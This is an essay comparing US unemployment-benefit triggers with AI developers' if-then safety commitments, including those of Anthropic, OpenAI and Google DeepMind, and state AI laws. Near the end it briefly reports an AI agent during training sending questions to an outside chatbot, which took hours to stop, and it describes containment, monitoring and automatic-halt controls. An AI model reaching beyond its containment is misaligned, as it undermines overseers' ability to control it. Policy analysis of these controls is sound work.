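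In the summer of 2021, governors in 26 states moved to end some or all of the federal pandemic benefits early, though courts in Indiana and Maryland intervened. Most planned to end the extra weeks of benefits, the $300 weekly supplement, and the separate program for people such as the self-employed, while a few ended only the supplement. The governors argued that the benefits were keeping people from taking jobs that employers couldn't fill.

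The evidence gives them some support. *Did Pandemic Unemployment Benefits Reduce Employment?* (Holzer, Hubbard and Strain, 2021) found that the rate at which unemployed people of prime working age moved into jobs rose by about two-thirds in states that ended the programs early. *Early Withdrawal of Pandemic Unemployment Insurance* (Coombs, Dube and colleagues, 2021) used bank records to follow people who had been on benefits that spring. By early August, ending the programs had cut the share receiving benefits by about 35 percentage points and raised the share in work by about 4.4 points, so roughly one more person was in work for every eight who lost their benefits. Neither result isolates the effect of the extra weeks, because most of these states ended several programs at once.

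Party seems to have influenced the early exits more than unemployment did, so it is hard to see them as an attempt to fix a flawed rule. The governors' argument may still be right, but the benefits cost the states nothing, and all but one of the 26 governors who ended them early were Republicans, a much sharper partisan split than differences in local job markets would produce.

### Lapses and the cutoff of January 2014

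Emergency programs expire unless Congress acts, and Congress has often been late. The 1991 program closed to new claimants on October 2, 1993, and the president didn't sign its renewal until November 25. In December 2002 Congress adjourned without renewing that year's program, which lapsed for 11 days. Congdon and Vroman count three breaks in 2010, the longest lasting seven weeks, from the end of May to July 22.

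Congress usually made the renewals retroactive, so most people eventually got their money. But when a program lapsed, claimants tended to stop filing, and many then had to apply again. States learned to tell people to keep claiming benefits from a program that had lapsed, and reported that this was difficult to explain.

Haste and complexity also wasted money. From mid-1992, the law let some people who had newly qualified for regular benefits choose the 1991 program instead. According to Nicholson and Needels, this option used 12 to 16 percent of the program's funds, mostly on people who weren't long-term unemployed, and saved the states from paying regular benefits. The program also had to cover people who had run out of benefits before it began. They made up perhaps 30 percent of those who collected in its first phase, and state computer systems were poor at finding them.

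The most abrupt failure came at the end of 2013. The law then allowed an unemployed person up to 67 weeks beyond regular benefits, 47 from the emergency program and 20 from EB, though people in states with lower unemployment could get far less. The emergency program ended on December 28 with no phase-out, and EB's three-year lookback and full federal funding expired within days of it. EB returned to its ordinary formula while unemployment was falling, so nobody could qualify for extra weeks in January 2014.

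Unemployment was still high in much of the country. The Economic Policy Institute's *Congressional decisions after the Great Recession led to cutoffs of UI aid* counts the states that would have kept paying extra weeks of benefits if those weeks had ended only when a state's unemployment rate fell to a set level. With a 6 percent cutoff, 27 states would still have offered extra weeks in 2014 and 14 in 2015. With a 5 percent cutoff, the numbers are 37 and 29. The 6 percent figures are more relevant because 5 percent is low for an emergency, and 6 percent is close to the 6.5 percent at which the TUR option can switch EB on.

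Congdon and Vroman cite research finding that when workers used up even their extended benefits around the time of the Great Recession, the poverty rate among their families rose by 13 percentage points. Food stamps and other programs replaced only a fraction of the lost income.

### Do extra weeks raise unemployment?

Opponents have long argued that extending benefits prolongs the unemployment it is meant to relieve. The claim is hard to test because benefits are extended when unemployment is high, so the two go together whichever causes the other.

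Acosta and colleagues avoid this problem by using the trigger options. Two states may have equally high unemployment, yet only one pays EB because only that one adopted the easier trigger years before. Comparing such states separates the effect of the extra weeks from the effect of a bad economy, as long as states don't adopt options just when their unemployment is about to change direction. They looked for unusual trends before states adopted the options and found none that were statistically significant.

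This method produced the estimate that 13 more weeks of benefits raise the unemployment rate by 0.28 points when benefits would otherwise last less than 60 weeks. In a state with 3 million people in the labor force, that is about 8,400 more unemployed people. For longer durations, the estimated change is -0.03 points. Including the pandemic makes the estimates somewhat larger but less precise.

The difference arises because most people leave unemployment benefits long before a year has passed, so few remain to be influenced by what happens in week 80. This also limits how many people the last weeks of benefits can help.

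Other studies of the Great Recession mostly found small effects, which fits, since benefits already lasted very long by then. One study described by Congdon and Vroman estimated that EB and the emergency program together raised unemployment by 0.1 to 0.5 points in January 2011, when the rate was about 9 percent. Much of that increase came from people who kept looking for work instead of giving up, and so still counted as unemployed. Another study estimated that extending benefits from 26 to 99 weeks raised unemployment by no more than 0.3 points, although Acosta and colleagues argue that its method may understate the effect. A few studies have found much larger effects.

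Research on individual claimants from earlier recessions points in the same direction as the estimate for shorter durations. Nicholson and Needels conclude that each additional week of benefits lengthens unemployment by 0.1 to 0.4 weeks. Thirteen more weeks of benefits would therefore lengthen the average spell by about one to five weeks.

The case against the first 13 extra weeks of benefits is stronger than the case against the 99-week maximum, which critics after 2009 tended to complain about. Extended Benefits (EB) provides those 13 weeks, and Congress granted them when it suspended the lookback in the 1970s. The estimates also suggest that the 1981 act was better than its reputation, because it removed extra weeks where benefits were short and unemployment was modest.

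But they don't show that such extensions are a mistake, because a rise of 0.28 points has to be weighed against the help families get and the money those families spend in a weak economy. One study that Congdon and Vroman cite estimates that the extensions of 2008 to 2013 prevented about 1.3 million foreclosures.

### Was Congress unable to keep its word?

A rule is time-inconsistent if the choice that looks best in advance stops looking best when the time comes to act, even though nothing unexpected has happened. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott illustrated the problem in 1977 with the example of a flood plain. The government would like to announce that it will never build dams there, so that nobody builds houses. But once the houses are there, protecting them is worth the expense, and people who expect this build anyway.

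Unemployment benefits could work the same way. A government might want to promise that payments will stop after 26 weeks, so that people look hard for work from the start. But once a million people reach week 26 without a job, the government can no longer change how hard they searched, and paying them does obvious good. If workers expect the payments to continue, the promise won't make them search harder.

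The end dates of the emergency programs fit this account best. Congress kept setting dates and then moving them, and it extended the 2008 program through 11 further acts. The fit is still loose, because unemployment stayed high for longer than most people had expected, which is a good reason to change a date, and because Congress let the end date of December 2013 stand.

The suspension of the lookback doesn't fit, because the lookback was never the best rule in advance. In 1994, with the recession over and no benefits at stake, the federal Advisory Council on Unemployment Compensation recommended a total unemployment rate threshold of 6.5 percent with no lookback. The Congressional Research Service reports that the council called comparisons with past years "not helpful", since they switched Extended Benefits on too late and off too early. The council didn't favor improvised generosity either,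 and described the emergency extensions as "extremely inefficient".

By the same standard, Congress failed to keep the three-year lookback it introduced in 2010 as a repair. It knew the old formula was faulty but let it return after three years.

The 1981 act contradicts the usual form of the theory, in which lawmakers are too lenient when a rule binds. Congress made benefits harder to get soon after the national trigger had activated them in every state, because lawmakers objected to the cost.

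Expecting Congress to step in seems to have done some harm, but more to how states behaved than to how unemployed people searched for work. If Congress can be relied on to pay for all the extra benefits in a bad recession, a state gains little by adopting an easier trigger for Extended Benefits (EB) and paying half the cost itself. This may help explain why so few states had the optional total unemployment rate (TUR) trigger before 2009. Each emergency program weakened the incentive to fix the permanent one, which made the next emergency program more necessary.

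A promise to halt AI development is closer to the flood plain case. A developer gives up little by making it while none of its models is near the threshold. By the time one is, the developer has paid for the training, and keeping the promise means giving up revenue and perhaps a lead over its rivals. This is foreseeable from the start, so a developer may later want to change the rule without having learned anything new about it. An amendment is therefore more believable as a repair if the developer makes it well before any model is near the threshold than if a finished model is ready for release. But a late amendment can still be a repair, since Congress didn't act on the fault in the lookback until states with high unemployment had begun to lose their benefits.

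## Would earlier or automatic triggers have done better than Congress?

In the recessions of 2001 and 2007–09, the automatic triggers that economists commonly propose would have provided about as many extra weeks of benefits as Congress did, but more of those weeks would have gone to people in places where jobs were easier to find. The triggers would have been steadier than Congress, which let benefits lapse several times and ended them abruptly in January 2014. Their speed would have depended on what they measured. A trigger that requires high unemployment is slow, while one that responds to rising unemployment is quick but can be wrong, as it was in 2024.

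### Waiting for 6.5 percent

The Great Recession began in December 2007, but the national unemployment rate did not reach 6.5 percent until October 2008. Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber (2022), in *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration*, use this ten-month gap to show how slow a threshold can be. The total unemployment rate (TUR) option for Extended Benefits (EB) has the same 6.5 percent threshold. Each state's eligibility depends on its own rate, so some states would have reached the threshold before October 2008 and others later. The option also averages the rate over time and requires a wait before payments start, both of which add to the delay.

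Ten months is longer than regular benefits last. A worker who lost a job in the first month of the recession and qualified for 26 weeks of benefits would have used them up by the following summer, and someone already unemployed that December would have used them up sooner. Earlier extensions would have helped both.

In 2008, Congress started its emergency extension before the national unemployment rate reached this 6.5 percent threshold. Heather Boushey and Jeffrey Wenger, writing for the Center for American Progress, agreed that Congress had acted fairly quickly. But they argued that a good trigger would have done more for the states that entered recession first, because those states had to wait until the rest of the country was in trouble too.

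Only people who have exhausted their regular benefits receive an extension, so no trigger can make it reach everyone quickly. Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese (2019), in *Unemployment Insurance and Macroeconomic Stabilization*, therefore proposed paying every recipient an extra $50 a week whenever EB is on. They also proposed that benefits last 60 weeks when a state's unemployment rate passes 9 percent, and 73 weeks when it passes 10. The $50 would reach people who had just lost their jobs, but only once EB had switched on.

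### The Sahm rule

In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed a faster signal to start direct payments to individuals in a recession. The Sahm rule signals a recession when the average national unemployment rate over the latest three months is at least 0.5 percentage points above the lowest such average in the previous 12 months. If the lowest average was 4 percent, the signal comes at 4.5 percent, two points below the TUR option's threshold.

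Like the EB lookback, the Sahm rule compares the present with the recent past, so it would be a bad way to decide when to end benefits. If unemployment jumped to 10 percent and stayed there, U − M would be back at zero after about 15 months. A sensible program would use the rule only to start benefits, and the level of unemployment to decide how long they continue.

The Sahm rule was triggered in the summer of 2024. Unemployment had risen from 3.4 percent in April 2023 to 4.3 percent in July 2024 (Congressional Research Service, *The Sahm Rule Trigger*, 2024), and U − M was 0.53, just over the threshold. A few days earlier, Sahm had warned that the rule was probably overstating labor market weakness because the pandemic and immigration had changed the supply of workers (Fortune, 2024). On the day the rule was triggered, she said that "this time really could be different" (Daniel, *This recession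 indicator is flashing red*, 2024).

Immigration can set off the rule without any layoffs. Suppose a region has a million people working or looking for work, and 40,000 of them are unemployed, a rate of 4.0 percent. If 6,000 people arrive and start looking for jobs, the rate rises to about 4.6 percent, even though no one has lost a job.

No recession followed. That October, Atkinson noted in *Rising unemployment does not mean recession is inevitable* (Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas) that growth was still solid and that forecasters expected unemployment to rise only modestly. The economy grew 2.5 percent in 2024, according to the anonymous blog atpercent, which adds that a recession had followed within months of every earlier signal since 1970. By September 2025 unemployment had edged up to 4.4 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18 states had unemployment rate increases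 from September 2024 to September 2025* (2025).

If Congress had tied extra weeks of benefits to the Sahm rule, every state would have started paying them when national unemployment was 4.3 percent. Jobs had become harder to find, which is one argument for the payments. But newcomers who have never worked in the United States can't draw unemployment benefits, so any rise in unemployment that they cause is a weak reason to extend benefits. Gruber said in an interview with MIT that a lower threshold might get benefits to people a month earlier but risks paying for a downturn that never comes.

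### Simulating 18 policies

Comparing automatic triggers with what Congress did requires knowing how many people in each state would have been in their 30th or 50th week of unemployment at each point in a recession. Published unemployment rates don't include this, so Chodorow-Reich and colleagues simulated individuals' working lives week by week from 1996 to 2019.

Each week, each simulated person has a job, is on temporary layoff, is otherwise unemployed and eligible for benefits, is unemployed but ineligible, or is outside the labor force. The chance of moving between these groups depends on the state of the economy and the person's history. The economists set these chances so that the total simulated flows between employment, unemployment and being outside the labor force match the official ones. They could then apply any benefit rule to the simulated people and count the weeks of benefits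 they would have received between 2001 and 2015.

They tested every combination of three choices, which makes 18 policies.

| Choice | Versions tested |
|---|---|
| Early trigger | None, or 26 or 52 extra weeks of benefits, available for six months after a national Sahm signal |
| State unemployment threshold | One tier: 26 weeks at 6.5% |
| | Three tiers: 26 weeks at 6.5%, 39 at 7.5%, 52 at 8.5% |
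| | Four tiers: the same three, plus 13 weeks at 5.5% |
| When the trigger switches off | Hard landing or soft landing |

Suppose a state offers 26 extra weeks of benefits, and its unemployment rate drops below the threshold when someone has drawn six. With a hard landing, that person loses the other 20 weeks at once. Extended Benefits (EB) has a hard landing today. A soft landing would let them keep some or all of those weeks, which avoids a sudden loss of income but pays more benefits during a recovery. A 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress would provide a transition for people with weeks left when EB ends in their state.

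The economists also had to decide whether the Sahm signal should use national or state unemployment. A state signal could catch a recession that starts in one region, but early estimates of state unemployment are unreliable, and later revisions can erase an apparent rise. The economists compared how each state's unemployment rate changed in the six months after each kind of signal. After a national signal, the state's rate rose by at least another percentage point in about half the cases and never fell. After a state signal, the rate often stayed level or fell, even when the signal required a rise of a full point instead of half a point.

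They chose the national version because it gave fewer false alarms and missed few of the steep rises that a state signal caught. It would bring back something like the national trigger that Congress abolished in 1981, though only for six months at a time. The evidence for it is weaker than it looks, because the states' experiences came from only two national recessions. The simulation's data also end before the false alarm of 2024.

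### Why Congress came out ahead

Chodorow-Reich and colleagues judged each policy's targeting by the unemployment rate and the number of job vacancies per unemployed person where people received the extra weeks. They gave more weight to the states and months with more recipients. A policy scored well if most of its benefits went to people in places with high unemployment and few vacancies.

Adding the early Sahm trigger made targeting worse on this measure, whatever the number of tiers and the type of landing. With the trigger, the average week of benefits went to a stronger labor market, because the Sahm rule can start benefits when unemployment is very low but beginning to rise.

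Congress did better than the automatic policies. Its extensions reached about the same share of people who had exhausted regular benefits as two of the automatic policies, one with four tiers and no early trigger, and the other with three tiers plus 26 weeks after a Sahm signal. For the same total cost, Congress paid benefits when there were fewer vacancies per unemployed person. This is surprising because economists usually expect legislators to act after a recession has already eased.

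The result is also weaker evidence against early triggers than it may seem. The measure uses conditions in the month of the payment, so benefits paid at the start of a downturn count as poorly targeted however bad the next year turns out to be. Helping someone who ran out of benefits in early 2008 would have lowered a policy's score because the labor market still seemed fairly healthy, even though it was about to collapse.

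Congress had an advantage too, because it could look at each recession before deciding, while the simulated rules had to treat both recessions alike. The simulation also compared Congress with common proposals, not with the best possible rule. Still, the result refutes the idea that almost any automatic rule would have spent the money more sensibly than Congress did.

The economists caution that Congress, by their count, let emergency benefits lapse seven times between 2002 and 2012, and that a good average over 15 years is little comfort to someone whose payments have just stopped. They also argue that people could plan their spending and job search better if they knew the rules in advance. With less to fear, workers who still have jobs might save less and spend more, which would help the economy in a recession. Finally, Congress acted well in two recessions but may not in the next.

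These results are weak evidence for leaving AI safeguards to improvised decisions. Congress could wait and see because it can pay benefits late, whereas a developer can't recall weights it has published. False alarms are a problem for AI developers too, because a trigger set early enough to be safe will sometimes impose safeguards on a model that turns out to be harmless. But a developer can lift safeguards that prove unnecessary, so an early trigger makes more sense for AI than for unemployment benefits.

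### Would automation cost more?

Chodorow-Reich and colleagues conclude that making such policies automatic would add almost nothing to federal spending, since the three- and four-tier policies would have cost about as much as Congress's own extensions. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, would still report a large cost because it has to compare a bill with current law, which contains no emergency extension for the next recession.

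Suppose an automatic program would pay out $100 billion in a recession, and Congress would otherwise spend the same amount on an emergency extension. The program would not change what the government spends, but if the CBO puts the chance of a recession in the coming years at one in two, it will report an expected cost of $50 billion. The program's sponsors would have to defend that cost when few voters are worried about unemployment, whereas Congress votes on an emergency extension when many are.

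Gruber told MIT that "in some sense" this is why the United States never gets automatic triggers, though he didn't blame the CBO for following its mandate. It can't be the only reason, since states also prefer emergency extensions, which cost them nothing.

The argument that automatic triggers add no cost assumes Congress would have acted anyway, which conflicts with the argument that they protect workers in case Congress does not act. The more likely a future Congress is to do nothing, the more appropriate the CBO's comparison with current law seems.

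Cost also depends on the proposal. The American Enterprise Institute (2022), a conservative-leaning think tank, examined a prominent plan for "automatic stimulus" and found that it would have greatly increased the amount and duration of benefits in the previous two recessions. The simulation tested other policies and stopped before the pandemic, so the two findings don't contradict each other. But an automatic plan can cost more than what Congress passes, and its supporters can't use a study of different rules to show that it wouldn't.

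### Could a better formula have fixed EB?

Wenger and Walters (2006), in *Why triggers fail (and what to do about it)*, examined whether EB's own triggers could be improved. They ran policy simulations on weekly claims and unemployment data from 1970 to 2005 and concluded that the existing triggers fail as a way of extending benefits and that minor adjustments were unlikely to help.

They proposed "fix point" triggers instead, which outperformed every trigger Congress had enacted, as well as other common proposals, on timeliness, breadth and duration. The name suggests a comparison with a fixed level of unemployment rather than one that moves forward every year. Boushey and Wenger later described a similar aim, a trigger that turns on when unemployment rises and off when it returns to normal.

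Comparing a state's unemployment rate with a fixed baseline would remove the main fault in the lookback. In the earlier example, a state's insured unemployment rate rose from an average of 4.4 percent to 5.4 percent and stayed there, yet EB stopped after a year. If the state had kept comparing its rate with the original 4.4 percent, EB would have continued until the rate fell below 5.28 percent.

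Wenger and Walters's finding is compatible with Congress's good showing in the later simulation, because the two studies made different comparisons. Wenger and Walters compared triggers with one another and favored those that reached more people, sooner and for longer, while Chodorow-Reich and colleagues compared triggers with Congress and favored benefits that went to weak labor markets. A new formula could easily be much better than EB's and still target benefits less well than Congress did.

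Congress had earlier asked the Department of Labor to study alternative triggers. *Extended Benefit Triggers*, a 1994 report by Corson and Rangarajan of the research firm Mathematica, found that TUR triggers set at the rates in then-recent legislation covered substantially more people who had exhausted their benefits than the IUR triggers in EB or the temporary program then running. It also found that a trigger with a lookback needed a substantially lower unemployment threshold to cover as many people as one without.

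Although the TUR was a better indicator than the IUR, it made little difference nationally for its first decade or so, because adopting it was optional and few states did. The Department of Labor counted 28 cases from 1993 to 2006 in which a state switched on EB through the TUR option but would not have qualified through the IUR. About 330,000 people started on EB in those cases, at a total cost of about $310 million, or $22 million a year. Alaska accounts for 13 of the 28 cases, one in each year from 1993 to 2005.

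### The month without an unemployment rate

All these triggers depend on someone measuring unemployment. Much of the federal government shut down from October 1 to November 12, 2025, because Congress had not approved its funding. The Census Bureau did not conduct the monthly household survey for October or collect the answers later, so that month has no official unemployment rate, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey*.

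The states had no rates for October either, and their September rates came late. California planned to publish its September rate on December 12, according to the California Employment Development Department's *Federal Shutdown’s Aftermath Further Delays California Labor Market Data Reporting* (2025). November's survey went ahead, but only 64 percent of households responded, the lowest share on record. A change in the national rate had to be at least 0.26 percentage points to be statistically significant, up from 0.21 in September.

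The law tells the Department of Labor to average a state's TUR over the "most recent 3 months for which data for all States is published". It doesn't say whether those months have to be consecutive. Suppose a state's rate was 6.2 percent in July, 6.3 in August, 6.4 in September and 6.8 in November, and that it passed the lookback. There are at least three ways to decide whether it qualified for EB once November's figure was out:

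| Method | Months averaged | Average | EB on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip October and go back one month further | August, September, November | 6.5% | Yes |
| Average whatever exists in the latest three months | September, November | 6.6% | Yes |
| Require three consecutive months | July, August, September | 6.3% | No |

Skipping October fits the wording of the law most naturally. Averaging two months has a precedent, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics decided to calculate the annual rate for 2025 from 11 months. But the Bureau refused to publish a rate for the last quarter of 2025 because it considered two months too few for a reliable estimate. If the months had to be consecutive, the July-to-September average would have stayed in force until January's figures came out, however much unemployment rose.

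The statute leaves the decision to the Secretary of Labor, and the department does not seem to have published one. It used program letters to state agencies to explain the TUR calculation in the 1990s and to change its rounding in 2011. But *UIPL 08-26* was about travel to a conference, and the seven numbered letters before it covered matters such as pensions and disaster benefits. None of the next nine, ending with *UIPL 01-27*, was about the missing month or the EB triggers.

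The gap did no harm because unemployment was low. In September 2025 the highest rates were 6.2 percent in the District of Columbia and 5.6 percent in California, both under the threshold. The Department of Labor reported that no state was paying EB in the week ending November 1, and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?* shows that EB was still off everywhere a year later. In a recession, the choice between these methods could have determined whether thousands of people were paid.

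The missing month can also cause trouble after 2025 because of the lookback. Late in 2026, a state's average for August to October has to be compared with the same months of 2025, one of which has no data. The problem will return late in 2027, when 2025 is the earlier of the two comparison years. A state can qualify against either year, so it could still use the other one, but it might not qualify against that year.

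The mandatory trigger was less vulnerable to the shutdown because it uses the IUR, which states calculate from their own records of benefit claims. The Economic Policy Institute's *Amid the shutdown data blackout* pointed out that those records kept coming during the shutdown. The IUR misses many long-term unemployed people, but a flawed second indicator from a different source is useful when the better one is unavailable.

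An AI commitment can also lack the data it depends on, for instance if a developer postpones a capability test or the test doesn't work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had nothing to gain from a missing survey, but a developer may gain from a missing test, because if the commitment applies only once a test shows a dangerous capability, the developer can avoid triggering its safeguards by not testing. The safer rule is to treat a model as if it had crossed the threshold until someone tests it.

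## What do AI if-then commitments promise today?

In late 2026, the leading AI developers promise less than Karnofsky's formula, which calls for specified safeguards when a model has a dangerous capability and a halt if those safeguards aren't ready. OpenAI's policy comes closest. Anthropic promises to delay a model only under conditions that depend on its rivals, and Google DeepMind describes its policy as an aim. American state law makes developers publish a safety policy and follow it, but lets them decide what the policy requires. Europe goes further and expects developers to hold back models whose risks they judge unacceptable. Three bills in the US Congress would let the government decide which risks are unacceptable, but none had passed by early December.

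### Anthropic's conditional delay

The current version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on July 8, 2026. It has four capability thresholds:

- The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons.
- The model can replace the few world-class specialists needed to design new ones.
- People rely on the model so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely.
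- The model can automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams, above all in AI itself.

For each threshold, Anthropic states what it plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry. On known weapons, Anthropic "will maintain or improve on" its present protections, which include filters that block dangerous exchanges. Its recommendation for the industry is that a developer "should make a strong argument" that neither people who use the model nor people who steal it will become much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard too, but "cannot make guarantees".

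The difference between the industry recommendation and Anthropic's own plan matters more for new weapons. The recommendation would probably require security that can hold off well-funded attackers. Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its present ones to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on the worst threats. The plan would not require a halt if those protections fell short of the recommendation. In May 2025, by contrast, Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

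In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay, but only for "highly capable" models (those that cross the research threshold) and only in two situations. If it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

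Suppose two rivals are about to build highly capable models, one with strong safeguards and the other with weak ones. Anthropic has promised no delay in this case, because it isn't in the lead and not all its competitors are safe. It left this gap deliberately, arguing that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. Anthropic also wouldn't have to delay if it lacked information, because both of its promises to delay require good evidence about companies that keep their work secret. It concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either situation applies. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider pausing", which is not a commitment.

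Anthropic's promise to delay takes effect only once the company has ruled out a dangerous rival. Karnofsky's suggested escape clause would instead end a promise already in force when a rival got close.

The research threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one, so the gain would have to be 81-fold (9 × 9).

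This is a kind of lookback, but a better one than in Extended Benefits (EB). Anthropic compares the current pace with the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much to research, so the baseline doesn't rise as AI increases the pace.

The July revision, however, brought back some of the old weakness. Anthropic now says that the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even when it is dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. If a chip shortage halved the pace of progress and AI doubled it again, the pace would be back where it started and this test would not be met. Anthropic reasons that such a trend may well continue instead of accelerating, much as the Department of Labor defends the lookback as a test of whether unemployment is still rising. But a model that can double the pace of research is just as powerful during a chip shortage,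 though the test of replacing staff might still catch it.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If their case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must also approve it.

Nobody outside Anthropic can penalize a breach of the policy. Employees can report a breach anonymously, and Anthropic must investigate. It must tell the board promptly if the report proves true and involves a material safety risk, and it "may" tell the public. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

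Anthropic also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose contents it calls "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Its plans for the research threshold include ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development work, and in-house testers who find more jailbreaks than its bug bounty participants. Anthropic will report whether it meets its goals, so missing one leads to an explanation rather than a delay. It also "will strive to avoid" weakening a goal simply because it can't reach it.

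### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a more direct rule. The company says it does "not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until it has sufficiently minimized the risks. At the higher Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. This covers the risk of theft or escape, which a ban on release alone would not.

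The rule is in use. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

The rule is clear about what must happen, but it puts no number on "sufficiently", so deciding whether the condition has been met takes judgment. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, recommends safeguards. Senior management can approve or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI also has an escape clause of the kind Karnofsky described. When it published this version in 2025, it said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

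In November 2026, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards at three stages: research, use by its own staff, and public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring. Once staff or customers use a model, the company relies more on training the model to behave well and on filters that block dangerous requests. Before a model moves to the next stage, it must pass a safety review covering both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

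One of these safeguards is almost as automatic as the EB trigger. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without an internet connection. If a model reaches the internet anyway and the monitoring system detects it, the system alerts the security team and automatically stops the job. A separate control lets staff cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of ordering a halt. In September, OpenAI had taken about two and a half hours to stop a job in which an AI agent had sent questions to an outside chatbot.

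The stop can be automatic here because a computer can detect the trigger. OpenAI could not automate its capability thresholds in the same way, because deciding whether a model could help a novice build a weapon requires judgment.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. It sorts models into capability tiers. If the remaining risk is too high, "the model is not deployed unless" OpenAI adds measures that reduce the risk enough. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Anthropic's promise to delay treats uncertainty in the opposite way, since no delay is due if there is doubt about competitors.

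This framework has no tiers for manipulation of people, such as interference in elections. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may deal with this risk better than testing beforehand. That may be true, but it leaves one of the four kinds of risk in the framework without a capability trigger.

When OpenAI writes about next steps, it shifts from saying what it will do to saying what everyone should do. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers "should" have to document safety before continuing a major training run. It calls the full version, a structured argument like those used in aviation, an "aspirational north star". OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* treats the pace of development as a matter for joint action by companies and governments. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that,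 in a later proposal, the company asked for shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards work, but left the exact threshold open.

OpenAI's rules may change soon. In August the company was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### Google DeepMind's aims

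Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, is "a set of protocols that aims to address severe risks". It uses Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. According to Google DeepMind's website, the framework involves detecting when a model reaches such a level, preparing plans to reduce the risk, and bringing in outsiders "where required or appropriate". The website summary does not mention a halt. It does say the protocols "ensure" the company's models remain reliable, a stronger word than the framework's "aims".

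Google DeepMind has been similarly cautious about warning governments. If a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious unmitigated risk to the public, the company "aim[s] to share information" with the appropriate authorities where this would help to make AI safe (Google DeepMind, 2025).

Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the April version an improvement, partly because of a stronger security standard. But it found the new governance section thin, and noted that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment, with little external accountability.

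Ranking the three companies by their verbs would overstate the difference between them, because a developer that decides for itself when a risk is "sufficiently minimized" can release a model almost as freely as one that merely aims to reduce the risk. With a firm verb, employees and journalists can still more easily show that a company has broken its word. The verb matters more where the law requires companies to keep their promises.

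### Laws that hold developers to their own policies

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including all three of these, agreed to publish thresholds for intolerable risk. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This follows Karnofsky's formula but leaves each company to fill in the details. The agreement was voluntary and had no penalties. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) reported on the company's progress before the next summit, in Paris. The Seoul commitments now matter mainly as a template for later rules.

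Williams and Freund point out that companies' voluntary policies later became a basis for legislation in California, New York and the European Union. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the website TensorFeed. These large developers must publish a policy on catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state.

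SB 53's trigger depends on the size of the model and the company, and the required response is to publish a document. The law doesn't define which capabilities are too dangerous or require anyone to stop. Congress would have done something similar in 1970 if it had told each state to write and follow its own rule for extra unemployment benefits. Some states would have written good rules, and others rules that never triggered the benefits.

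If a company breaks its published policy, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. The law also gives companies a reason to promise little, because a firm commitment is easier to break than an aim. But a developer that materially changes its policy has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it can't quietly weaken a promise.

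A company's strongest promises may also not be in its legally enforceable document. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework as its policy under SB 53, and keeps the Preparedness Framework, which it says "remains the foundation" of its approach, for practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for SB 53. A company could therefore break its more ambitious policy without breaking the one that California can enforce, although the two overlap.

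New York's RAISE Act follows much the same approach and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish and follow a safety policy and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in 2025 contained a true if-then rule, which barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed it.

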